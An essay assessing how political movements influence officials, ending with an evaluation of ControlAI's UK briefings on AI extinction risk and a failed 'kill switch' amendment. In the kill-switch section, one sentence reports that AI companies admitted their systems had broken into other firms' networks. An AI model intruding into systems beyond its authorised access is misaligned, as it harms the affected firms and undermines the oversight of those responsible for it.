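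Campaigns evidently thought the issue could win votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its published messaging for almost half of the key battleground races. One ad in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Super PACs, however, often avoided the subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with such ads may be grateful to the donors but has no mandate from voters on AI.

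### A better comparison

To isolate the effect of the money, an analyst could compare vote shares instead of counting wins. The analyst would match each candidate an AI group supported with candidates of the same party in similar districts where no AI group spent money, then compare how they did relative to forecasts. Matching by party would remove most of the effect of the national wave. The Republicans Public First supported would be especially useful to study, because if they lost by less than similar Republicans without its help, the money probably had some effect.

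This would still not settle the matter, because groups don't choose their races at random. Public First might pick a Republican who was already gaining support, and Tomorrow Together might pick an incumbent whose private polls looked bad. A comparison within a state can help, as it did with Governor Herrick of Ohio in 1905. Husted shared the ballot with a Republican candidate for governor, so comparing their votes would remove the effect of Ohio voters' feelings about Republicans that year, but not the effect of Brown's popularity or the crypto money.

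The groups could avoid the problem by tossing a coin to decide which close races to spend on, but this would need far more races than exist. If forecasts typically miss by about five points, detecting a one-point effect with 80% reliability would take roughly 390 races with the money and 390 without, and the House has only 435 seats. Randomising within a district would be more practical. The groups could send ads to some neighbourhoods and not others, then compare the vote in each. Super PACs have the budgets for this but little reason to publish a disappointing result.

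Until someone makes a comparison of this kind, the evidence supports only modest conclusions. The money probably helped some candidates a little, most plausibly in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates and a new candidate needs to become known. But the advocates lost the best-funded test, which was also a primary.

### What other politicians learned

Spending against one candidate can also warn others, as the Anti-Saloon League knew. After the New York primary, Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who said that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that it would target anyone who regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First signaled that it would support anyone who led the push for regulation.

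The crypto industry had shown how such a threat can work. When Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake immediately took credit, and one of its backers said that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career. For the threat to work, legislators only had to think the money might have beaten Brown and decide that opposing crypto wasn't worth the risk. When Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 despite the $64 million, the threat lost much of its force, whether or not the money had ever been effective.

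Bores's defeat could either discourage or encourage a state legislator thinking of writing an AI bill. The industry spent $8.1 million against Bores, and he lost. But he also gained national attention, finished a strong second and drew more than $13 million in support. In an interview with Sledge, Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios found that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after the primary.

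The industry seems to have learned more from the race than its critics did. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge calculated that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and thought the New York race had made the industry less visible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

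Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less from now on, and thinks this makes strong AI legislation more likely. That is reasonable for members in swing seats, but a Democrat in a safe seat has more to fear from a primary. A wave of Democratic victories in November doesn't show whether $8 million of attacks would end a member's career in a primary. Leading the Future still has over $20 million and has promised to return in 2028.

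The safety groups also gained a reputation, perhaps a better one than they earned. "We showed our might," Carson said after the election. Republicans who saw all ten of the populists' targets lose may decide to be more careful about AI, even if every one of those targets would have lost anyway. But a threat changes politicians' behaviour only if they can escape it by changing. The League would support anyone who voted dry. Husted, by contrast, sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres require, as opinion turned against the centres, and he remained a top target. A Republican who looks at his case might conclude that moving towards the sceptics gains him nothing.

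## Can persuasion or pressure convert officials already in office?

Movements can change how some sitting officials vote, mostly on issues that few voters follow and the parties have not yet fought over. There is much less evidence that movements change what officials believe, and many apparent converts probably agreed with the movement all along. Movements still have to work with sitting officials because elections replace them slowly.

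### Belief, pressure and help

A legislator who starts working for a movement's bill after meeting its lobbyists may have changed her mind about the policy. She may also think what she always thought but fear losing votes, or she may have agreed from the start and lacked the time or staff to act. A change of belief or a response to pressure counts as conversion, and help to someone who already agreed counts as activation. The difference should show when the movement turns its attention elsewhere:

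| What the movement did | Why the official acts | If the movement stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuaded | Thinks the policy is right | Probably carries on |
| Pressured | Expects to lose votes or money otherwise | Probably drifts back |
| Helped | Always agreed, and now has the means | Still votes for the policy but does less |

Much professional lobbying seems to consist of helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyists. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, note that lobbyists concentrate on these allies, avoid opponents, and seldom approach the undecided. This would waste most of their time if their job were persuasion. Vote buying doesn't explain the pattern well either. Interest groups' typical donations were well under $1,000, and one careful study found that farm groups gave each legislator only about $180 extra during the debate on the 1985 farm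 bill. Think tanks with no money to give also get access to legislators.

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying works like a matching grant. Legislators care about more issues than they have time to advance. Suppose a legislator's office spends 20 hours a week on housing and 20 on schools, and a tenants' group offers an hour of research for every hour the office spends on housing. The legislator now gets 40 hours of work on housing without caring about it any more than before. She may even move staff over from schools, because each hour on housing now achieves twice as much. A colleague who spends no time on housing gets nothing from the same offer.

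If this is right, the legislators whom lobbyists visit most will work hardest for the cause even if lobbying has never changed anyone's mind. Lobbying would seem to have influenced them because of a selection effect, in which the officials reached were already more likely to agree. This affects any campaign that counts the supporters it gains at meetings, as the AI safety group ControlAI does with its briefings. But a movement with allies and no champions may need to help its allies more than persuade them, since drafting a bill takes far more staff time than voting for one.

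Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, though they think the right conditions for this are uncommon. *Informational Lobbying* (Lerner 2020) describes the theory of counteractive lobbying, in which groups lobby their allies to stop the other side from winning them over. On that view, persuasion works, but part of its value is in keeping allies.

### Experiments with real legislators

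Randomised experiments avoid selection effects. Most have taken place in American state legislatures:

| Place and date | Legislators | What a random group received | Outcome | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Hampshire, published 2009 | 120 | Emails from constituents | Two votes on smoke-free workplaces | 20 points more support |
| Michigan, 2011 | 148 | Calls from constituents | Final vote on an anti-bullying bill | 11–12 points more support |
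| New Mexico, 2008 | 112 | A poll of their own district | Vote on the governor's spending plans | Votes much closer to constituents' views |
| One state, published 2022 | 120 | Lobbying in a restaurant or similar setting | Public support for education funding | About 12 points more support |
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 | Briefing from a citizen advocate | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | 1.2 points less, could be zero |
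| Same state and bills | 81 | Same briefing from a legislative staffer | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | 4 points more, could be zero |
| Northern state, 2016 | 210 | Research sheet from a college's lobbyist | Tweeting support for education funding | 1.4 points less, could be zero |
| Same state, 2017 | 206 | Same, by email and post | Tweeting support | 0.9 points less, could be zero |
| Same state, 2018 | 196 | Email from a trade association's president | Tweeting support | None: nobody tweeted |

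Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication, ran the New Hampshire experiment with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. In *Ask the expert*, Bergan (2023) calls its effect substantial. Magee (2020) gives the sample size in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a digest by the head of an education campaign group. The sample was a minority of the state's 424 legislators, so the estimated size of the effect is unreliable. If half of the sample received emails and the votes were close, a simple comparison would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from two to 38 points.

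For the Michigan study, Bergan and Richard Cole worked with a coalition that wanted schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill, asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it, and connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. Bergan and Cole set targets of 22, 33 or 65 calls for different legislators, and the larger numbers had no more effect than the smallest. The effect also did not vary detectably with the legislator's party or how competitive the district was.

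Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22, so legislators probably weren't calculating how many votes they might lose. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely that a handful of calls is enough to show them that somebody cares. In that case, the calls seem more like a reminder than a threat, and a reminder can move a legislator who already disliked bullying but had given the bill little thought. The experiment can't show whether the calls moved legislators like that or ones who had meant to vote no.

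For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent district results to a random half of the legislature. Magee reports that among the other half, constituents' support had almost no correlation with the legislator's vote. The poll therefore changed legislators' beliefs about their voters, which is different from changing their beliefs about the spending. The results also pushed some legislators towards voting no, so this tactic helps a movement only where the public already agrees with it.

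### When lobbyists supply the information

The last five results in the table come from four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). In the southern state, the advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members. He met in person with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and told them about four of 16 bills to help veterans. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% of bills when nobody briefed them. A staffer for the legislature's own veterans' caucus gave other members the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7%.

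Part of the staffer's large lead was due to chance, because he happened to get two bills that were already popular. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate his effect at four points, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The remaining gap between him and the advocate could also be due to chance. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier makes the result more believable, since his briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

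The three northern experiments tested something narrower. In the first two, the college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet support for two items in the state budget, and only a random group also got a page of research. The comparison therefore couldn't detect any effect of the request itself. Tweeting was also very rare. In 2016 about six legislators in 210 tweeted without the research and three with it. These experiments are good evidence that a fact sheet doesn't produce many public endorsements, but they don't show much about quieter forms of support.

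The restaurant study seems to contradict them, but its positive result depends on only a few legislators. Magee reports public support of 19.5% after social lobbying, 7.5% after lobbying in an office and 7.9% with no contact. Each group had about 40 legislators, so these rates amount to about eight supporters in the social lobbying group and three in each of the others.

### Why the results differ

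The most obvious difference between constituents and lobbyists is that constituents can vote, while most lobbyists can't offer or withhold many votes. Camp and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan that compared the two directly. A phone call from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators' support for the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. Smith, in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, reached a similar view after serving in the Missouri Senate. In his analysis, contributions had no significant effect on policy and contact from constituents had a substantial one. But this was not an experiment, and voters may contact legislators most about bills that were likely to pass anyway.

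The outcomes also differ. A legislator present for a final vote normally has to choose yes or no, so a small nudge can sway someone who is undecided. Cosponsoring a bill or tweeting about it is optional, and most legislators do neither. The votes in New Hampshire and Michigan were therefore easier to influence, and they required less commitment than a movement wants from an ally.

Officials also discount people they disagree with. Bergan describes surveys in which local and state policymakers rated an imaginary letter-writer as less knowledgeable if the letter opposed their own view. Citing a study reduced this problem somewhat. Party matters too. Magee summarises an experiment with 575 municipal officials in which conservatives were about 40 points more interested in learning about a policy if Republicans elsewhere had adopted it than if Democrats had. Among liberals, the gap was about 20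 points in the other direction. This suggests that a movement's existing allies may be its best persuaders within their own party.

None of this transfers easily to a major national law. Bergan notes that bullying got little press attention and that the parties had no clear positions on it, so he expects smaller effects on prominent and polarising issues. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do. Email campaigns have become so cheap to organise that legislators may no longer learn much from the number of messages they receive. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, based on a survey of state legislators, found that a larger number of messages made no difference to their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones.

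In Congress, even getting a meeting is difficult. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices to meet its members. All of these members were donors, but the organisation described them only as constituents to a randomly chosen group of offices. Magee reports that senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors had donated. This result does not show whether the meetings persuaded anyone.

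These experiments are the best evidence on lobbying, but they also largely leave out the officials with the most power to advance a bill, which makes them less useful for understanding champions. In the northern state, the college's lobbyist refused to let the researchers randomly assign party leaders, because he needed to contact them regardless. The last experiment left out key committee leaders.

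### What politicians see in a protest

Officials learn about protests mainly from the news, so researchers can study their reactions by varying news reports. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed invented television reports about a march for fairer treatment of asylum seekers to 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. They varied four qualities that Charles Tilly thought gave protest its force: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In some versions, for example, 5,000 people marched peacefully with one demand, while in others 500 people disagreed about why they were there and some broke shop windows.

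The politicians then rated the issue's importance, their agreement with the marchers, and their willingness to act, each from 0 to 10. Large numbers of marchers raised all three ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and unity among them had about the same effect. Peaceful behaviour raised agreement by about 0.4 but did not clearly affect willingness to act. Commitment, such as a plan to march again next week, had no clear effect. A protest with all four qualities scored 6.4 for agreement, and one with none scored 5.3.

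Politicians' earlier views mattered much more than protest. The model's most favourable type of politician, a left-wing French-speaking specialist who supported asylum seekers, would score about 8.6 for agreement, and the least favourable type about 2.4. The best protest moved politicians by less than a fifth of the gap between these two types. It appeared to move supporters and opponents by similar amounts. If so, a politician who starts at 2.4 would still disagree afterwards, but one who starts just below the midpoint might come to agree.

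Wouters and Walgrave's conclusion bears directly on the objection to political mediation. Most studies treat elite allies as given, they write, but protest can push politicians towards becoming allies, so movements "can to some extent create the conditions for their own success". Their experiment is better evidence that protest can move politicians in this direction than that the effect matters much. It compared one kind of protest with another, so it can't show what protest does compared with no protest. Each politician also watched two opposite versions in succession and answered immediately, while the contrast was fresh. And saying that they might ask a question in parliament didn't commit them to asking one.

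A later experiment complicates the finding about size. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* gave 1,003 local politicians descriptions of different protests. They were most responsive to peaceful protests, and the effect of large ones was mostly limited to the party's agenda. The paper's explanation is that politicians respond to protests they expect their own voters to support, which would make even a sympathetic reaction partly a calculation about elections.

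### President Truman and civil rights

Historians face the same difficulty with Harry Truman, whose apparent conversion on civil rights is among the most consequential of any American president. In late 1945 he stopped a federal committee from ordering Washington's transit company to end job discrimination, and the Black lawyer Charles Houston resigned from the committee in protest. By July 1948 Truman had asked Congress for a law against lynching and ordered an end to segregation in the armed forces.

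In *The Dynamics of Opportunity and Insurgent Practice* (2015), the sociologist Joshua Bloom gives Black anti-colonial activists much of the credit for Truman's support for civil rights. These activists, who included the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, saw American racism and European colonial rule as parts of one system. Earlier scholars had argued that large changes outside any movement's control, usually Black migration to northern cities and rivalry with the Soviet Union, made Truman favour civil rights, and that his support then gave Black activists their opportunity. Bloom argues that the activists acted first, exploiting a split that progressives had already opened in Truman's coalition and compelling him to become an advocate. He uses event structure analysis, which involves breaking a history into small events and working out which earlier events each one required.

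The events of 1946 fit this account reasonably well. In February a South Carolina police chief blinded Isaac Woodard, a Black veteran still in uniform. The National Negro Congress petitioned the new United Nations in June over the treatment of Black Americans, and in July a mob in Georgia shot and killed two Black couples. Robeson led a delegation to the White House in September to demand a federal law against lynching. He warned Truman that Black people would defend themselves if the government did not, and Truman refused to commit himself. But in December Truman created a committee on civil rights, whose report the next year supplied much of his programme.

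The main rival explanation is that Truman wanted Black votes. In *The Conversion of Harry Truman* (1991), the historian William Leuchtenburg writes that in 1938 Truman, then a senator, privately told a southern colleague that he sympathised with opponents of an anti-lynching bill. Truman said he would have to vote for it because Black voters in Kansas City and St Louis were too important to him. In November 1947 Truman's adviser Clark Clifford gave him a memo arguing that Black voters could decide several large northern states. Truman sent Congress his civil rights proposals less than three months later, and in 1948 he carried Ohio by only about 7,000 votes.

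The memo came too late to explain the committee, which Truman had created almost a year before. But he had known the value of Black votes since at least 1938, and his party had lost both houses of Congress a month before he created the committee. The two explanations also overlap. Henry Wallace, whom Truman had dismissed from the cabinet in September 1946, ran against him in 1948 with Robeson's support. Activists who gave Black voters another candidate to support made those votes less secure for Truman, so their pressure may have worked through electoral calculation.

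Truman's beliefs may have changed as well. Four days before Robeson's visit, Walter White of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) described Woodard's blinding to Truman, who was visibly shocked and wrote to his attorney general the next day. White's organisation was more moderate than Robeson's, so it is hard to say which wing of the movement deserves the credit. Event structure analysis doesn't resolve this, because it relies on the historian's judgement about what each event required. There is a strong case that Black protest affected the timing, but a weaker one that the anti-colonialists in particular compelled Truman.

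Truman still opposed the activists who had pushed him to support civil rights, and Bloom adds that his new position made it easier to repress them. The State Department cancelled Robeson's passport in 1950, and federal prosecutors charged Du Bois in 1951 with being an unregistered foreign agent, though a judge acquitted him.

### How parties change their positions

One president's motives are hard to establish, but a change across a whole party can be seen in its members' votes. Researchers can divide such a change into the conversion of sitting members and their replacement by new ones. In a hypothetical party with 200 seats, the number of members who support a cause rises from 80 to 140 over ten years. Half the members serve throughout, and support among them rises from 40 to 60. In the other 100 seats, where new members replace old ones, support rises from 40 to 80. Conversion then accounts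 for 20 of the 60 additional supporters and replacement for 40.

In *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), the political scientist David Karol found that incumbents who change their positions account for far more of the change in party positions than earlier scholars had thought. He describes parties as coalitions of groups that care intensely about particular issues, with politicians as the managers. When a group already in the coalition changes its mind, its politicians can follow quickly. When American unions turned against free trade around 1970, many Democrats in Congress did too. When a party takes in a new group, such as opponents of abortion, change is slower and depends more on newly elected politicians, but incumbents also change their positions. George H. W. Bush dropped his support for abortion rights when he became Ronald Reagan's running mate in 1980. Dick Gephardt,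 a Democratic congressman who had opposed abortion, shifted toward supporting abortion rights before he ran for president in 1988.

The politicians Karol studied changed position on single issues to satisfy groups within their own party. The close-election study found that electoral pressure did not change how politicians voted, but it averaged votes on many subjects and measured pressure from the other party, so it does not necessarily contradict Karol's finding.

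Conversion and replacement overlap in ways the arithmetic doesn't capture. Some of the 20 converts in the example may have moved because they saw colleagues lose primaries, so that replacing a few members helped convert others. Some of the newcomers may have changed their minds shortly before they ran, as Sheridan Downey did over the Townsend Plan. Karol's work implies that a movement gains most from conversion once a party depends on it, and can't expect incumbents to adapt in the same way if no party needs it.

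### Can disruption make sympathy unnecessary?

A movement may be able to win without making officials sympathetic. Young and Schwartz (2014), in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence*, argue that protesters can target the companies and institutions that oppose a reform instead of the politicians who would pass it. If protest makes opposition too costly for a business, the business may stop fighting the reform, and politicians face less pressure to reject it. Young and Schwartz describe five cases in which such protest contributed to policy change. They call it an effective and sometimes primary way to compel elected officials.

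This would reduce the importance of allies, but it contradicts political mediation less than it first appears to. Amenta and his co-authors also say that a movement facing unfriendly officials has to give them a motive. Young and Schwartz add that the movement can do this through a third party. But all five of their cases ended in some success, so the cases show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

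In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, the civil rights movement appears to have won desegregation measures without sympathetic officials. Black residents boycotted downtown shops before Easter, and in early May thousands of young people marched, facing police dogs and fire hoses. On 10 May, business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters and hire Black sales staff, although the city's police commissioner, Bull Connor, opposed any deal. In July the all-white city council, which was not an ally of the movement, repealed the segregation ordinances.

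A Supreme Court ruling could also explain the repeal. On 20 May the Court threw out the convictions of protesters in cities with segregation ordinances, including Birmingham, which left the ordinances almost unenforceable. The ruling can't explain the shops' concessions, because the agreement came ten days earlier. Disruption clearly influenced the businesses, but its effect on the council is less certain.

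In *The Economics of Movement Success* (2006), the political scientist Joseph Luders explains why businesses respond differently to protest. Each weighs what disruption costs it against what a concession would cost. A shop that depends on Black customers loses heavily from a boycott but little by desegregating if its competitors do too. A steel mill doesn't depend on shoppers, so it has less reason to concede.

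A national law required votes in Congress, which Alabama shopkeepers could not supply. President John F. Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in June 1963, partly because of Birmingham, but southern senators could block it with a filibuster. Ending the filibuster in June 1964 took 67 votes, and supporters got 71. The bill needed senators willing to vote for it and champions such as Hubert Humphrey, who managed it on the floor.

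Disruption can also fail against an official who is prepared to endure it. In August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike illegally. Their union had endorsed Reagan the year before, but he dismissed more than 11,000 of the strikers. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work kept most flights running. The controllers worked for the government, so this is not quite the indirect pressure that Young and Schwartz describe. But it shows that protesters gain little power from disrupting an institution that can easily replace them.

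Young and Schwartz's mechanism should therefore work best on officials who oppose a reform mainly because a powerful institution does. Once the institution drops its opposition, these officials have little reason to resist. Officials with strong objections of their own will still have them, and a complicated law still needs someone committed to getting it passed.

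## What have briefings on AI risk achieved?

The best-documented attempt to win over sitting officials on AI risk is the UK campaign of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. By 5 May 2026, 125 UK lawmakers had signed its statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, a view almost no politician anywhere had endorsed when the campaign started. It is much less clear how many of them changed their minds because of a briefing. The one amendment ControlAI helped write never came to a vote.

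### How the campaign works

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser there, says that she first looked for lawmakers with an interest in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to other lawmakers without an introduction. She followed up repeatedly, reasoning that a lawmaker who doesn't answer is usually just busy. Those who accepted got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two staff members.

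The briefings rely heavily on other people's authority. ControlAI staff show the lawmaker a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and point out that its signers include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. They then explain that developers don't fully understand the systems they train. Finally, they ask the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's own statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

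ControlAI's statement reports the 2023 warning, then says that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but doesn't ask for a ban.

After signing, some lawmakers speak publicly, question ministers or propose laws. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that in December 2025 MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles. The House of Lords held two debates on the threat in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium.

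| Date | Contact so far | Supporters | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 lawmakers briefed | Not given | About 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 126 first briefings with lawmakers, 14 with staff only | Over 100 | Not given |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% of those not already supportive |

The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, existing supporters began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less work. García Martínez also partly credits outside causes, such as sexualised deepfakes, which made the harms of AI harder for politicians to ignore.

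### What the conversion rate measures

The 48.5% figure comes from an evaluation that lgonza co-wrote in May 2026. It excludes lawmakers who supported the campaign before their meeting and anyone who signed without one. This is sensible, because a briefing can't have converted these people, but it means the rate doesn't explain all 125 signatures. Even if all 160 meetings were first briefings with lawmakers who had not yet signed, 48.5% of them would be only 78 people. Roughly 47 signatories, more than a third, must have signed for other reasons. The evaluation attributes only five to ten of them to constituents' emails, so colleagues may have recruited many of the rest.

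The rate also rose over time. If the first 70 briefings produced about 23 signatures, the next 90 must have produced about 55, or 61%. The pitch may have improved, but some lawmakers briefed early may also have signed late, and people introduced by a supporter are probably more inclined to agree than people who answer an unexpected email.

Lawmakers also choose whether to accept a meeting, and those who spend 45 minutes hearing a stranger's worries about AI are presumably more open to them than those who delete the email. This selection effect is milder than in ordinary lobbying, which mostly reaches existing allies. García Martínez found that 80–85% of the lawmakers in her early meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, so few can have had a settled view on whether it might cause extinction. The briefings may well have given many of them a new opinion, but they would probably have worked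 less well on the lawmakers who never replied.

The rate is far lower among all the lawmakers contacted. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says that the UK campaign started with cold outreach to all lawmakers. The evaluation puts the signatories at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the two Westminster chambers. But 32 of the signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and adding those bodies' 279 seats lowers the share to about 7.4%. The 78 signatures that briefings could explain come to less than 5% of this larger total. An organiser could use the 48.5% to predict whether a lawmaker who agrees to meet will sign, and the 5% to predict whether one who is sent an email will. Neither figure shows how many would have signed without a briefing.

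It is also hard to say how much a supporter risks by signing. Staffers and MPs told ControlAI at the outset that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". According to the evaluation, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed such a statement at the time. The first supporters therefore risked ridicule, though the risk was much smaller by the time the hundredth signed.

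The wording also makes it easy to sign. A Labour MP can sign to support a promise the Labour government made, and a Conservative can sign to complain that the government hasn't kept it. Neither has to vote against their party or give up anything else. A signature is therefore better evidence that lawmakers take the subject seriously than that they would make a sacrifice for it.

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

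The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight well-known UK campaigns and concludes that it was at or near the top for speed of recruitment, with fewer resources and advantages than any of the others. It recommends giving ControlAI more money. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The evaluation declares this conflict of interest and invites criticism.

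Their headline comparison mixes MPs with peers, who never face an election, and with members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories divide almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 are MPs. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering result:

| Campaign and aim | MPs gained | Period | MPs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, AI extinction risk | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
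| Zero Hour, a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | About 9 |

The other campaigns the evaluation compares with ControlAI's had less similar tasks. Greenpeace, for example, collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors.

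ControlAI had only about three people working on Parliament, but its rate per person is not exceptional either. It gained roughly 12 MPs a year per person, compared with 17 to 29 for the People's Pledge and 17 to 35 for Zero Hour, although Zero Hour also had some 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months before the start date used in the evaluation. Counting from September would lower ControlAI's overall rate to about 28 MPs a year.

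ControlAI had a harder start than the other campaigns, whose causes were already familiar. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge existed. ControlAI's achievement was to match Zero Hour's pace on a subject most MPs had never considered. But the two faster campaigns also contributed to national change. The Big Ask preceded the Climate Change Act of 2008, and according to the evaluation, the People's Pledge achieved more than ControlAI has so far.

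### The kill switch amendment

ControlAI's most ambitious result in Parliament is New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled it on 18 March 2026. Computer Weekly named ControlAI as a backer, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Sobel on it. Hall and Deardorff describe this kind of help, which is common practice. In the debate on NC12, for example, another MP thanked a different campaign for preparing his amendments and speech.

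The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have appealed to the High Court. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

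Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that the switch would cover the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) is narrower. Under it, an emergency exists only if an AI system has already contributed to a breach or failure of an important network and is available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The power would apparently not cover a dangerous system that a company was still developing in private, although preventing such systems is ControlAI's main aim.

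The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June. Two other Labour MPs spoke in favour of last-resort powers, but Sobel said he would not push the clause to a vote, according to the official record, Hansard (2026). The minister replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised network threatened national security, and that these orders could include isolating an AI model. The House voted down three other amendments, then passed the bill without a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

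A vote would probably have failed, but it would have shown which Labour signatories were willing to defy their own government. Sobel has done much of what a champion does. He tabled the clause, found cross-party sponsors and argued for it in at least two debates. It is unknown whether a briefing turned him into a champion. He has a degree in information systems, so he may have been readier than most to take up the issue.

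The amendment did not pass, but Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers when the bill was in the Lords, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. The government rejected the proposal in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which a spokesperson argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. This objection is serious, and ControlAI partly shares it, since it wants a global prohibition for the same reason.

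Then, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith's critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse.

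In June the minister had said that existing powers were enough, so the government had changed its position. Sobel and Clement-Jones may have contributed by repeatedly raising the subject on the same bill. But several AI companies had admitted over the summer that their systems had broken into other firms' networks, which could explain the change on its own. The government's clause also contains powers to inspect and test, which are different from the kill switch ControlAI had asked for.

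### Access to ministers

ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers, who can raise an issue but seldom decide policy, while the AI industry has concentrated on ministers. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, the evaluation counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, the industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI lab, DeepMind, had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held by all non-industry groups combined.

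As the evaluation points out, this isn't a fair comparison. ControlAI sought meetings with MPs and peers, whose meetings don't appear in these records, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Although the numbers can't show whether the industry changed any minister's mind, they do show how far ControlAI's supporters are from the people who make decisions. In the political mediation model, the 125 signatories are a resource for putting pressure on the government, but a favourable context would require sympathetic ministers and senior officials.

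### Results in other countries

ControlAI has since taken the same method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, Andrea reports. In Canada, a single staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held several hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, at which two ControlAI staff testified. Numbers in Germany also rose quickly, again with one staff member. These early results show that lawmakers outside Britain will take the meetings, but the reports don't give the share who signed anything, so it's unclear whether the UK's conversion rate holds elsewhere. A hearing also only puts an issue on the agenda, a kind of success that Amenta and colleagues think requires few special conditions.

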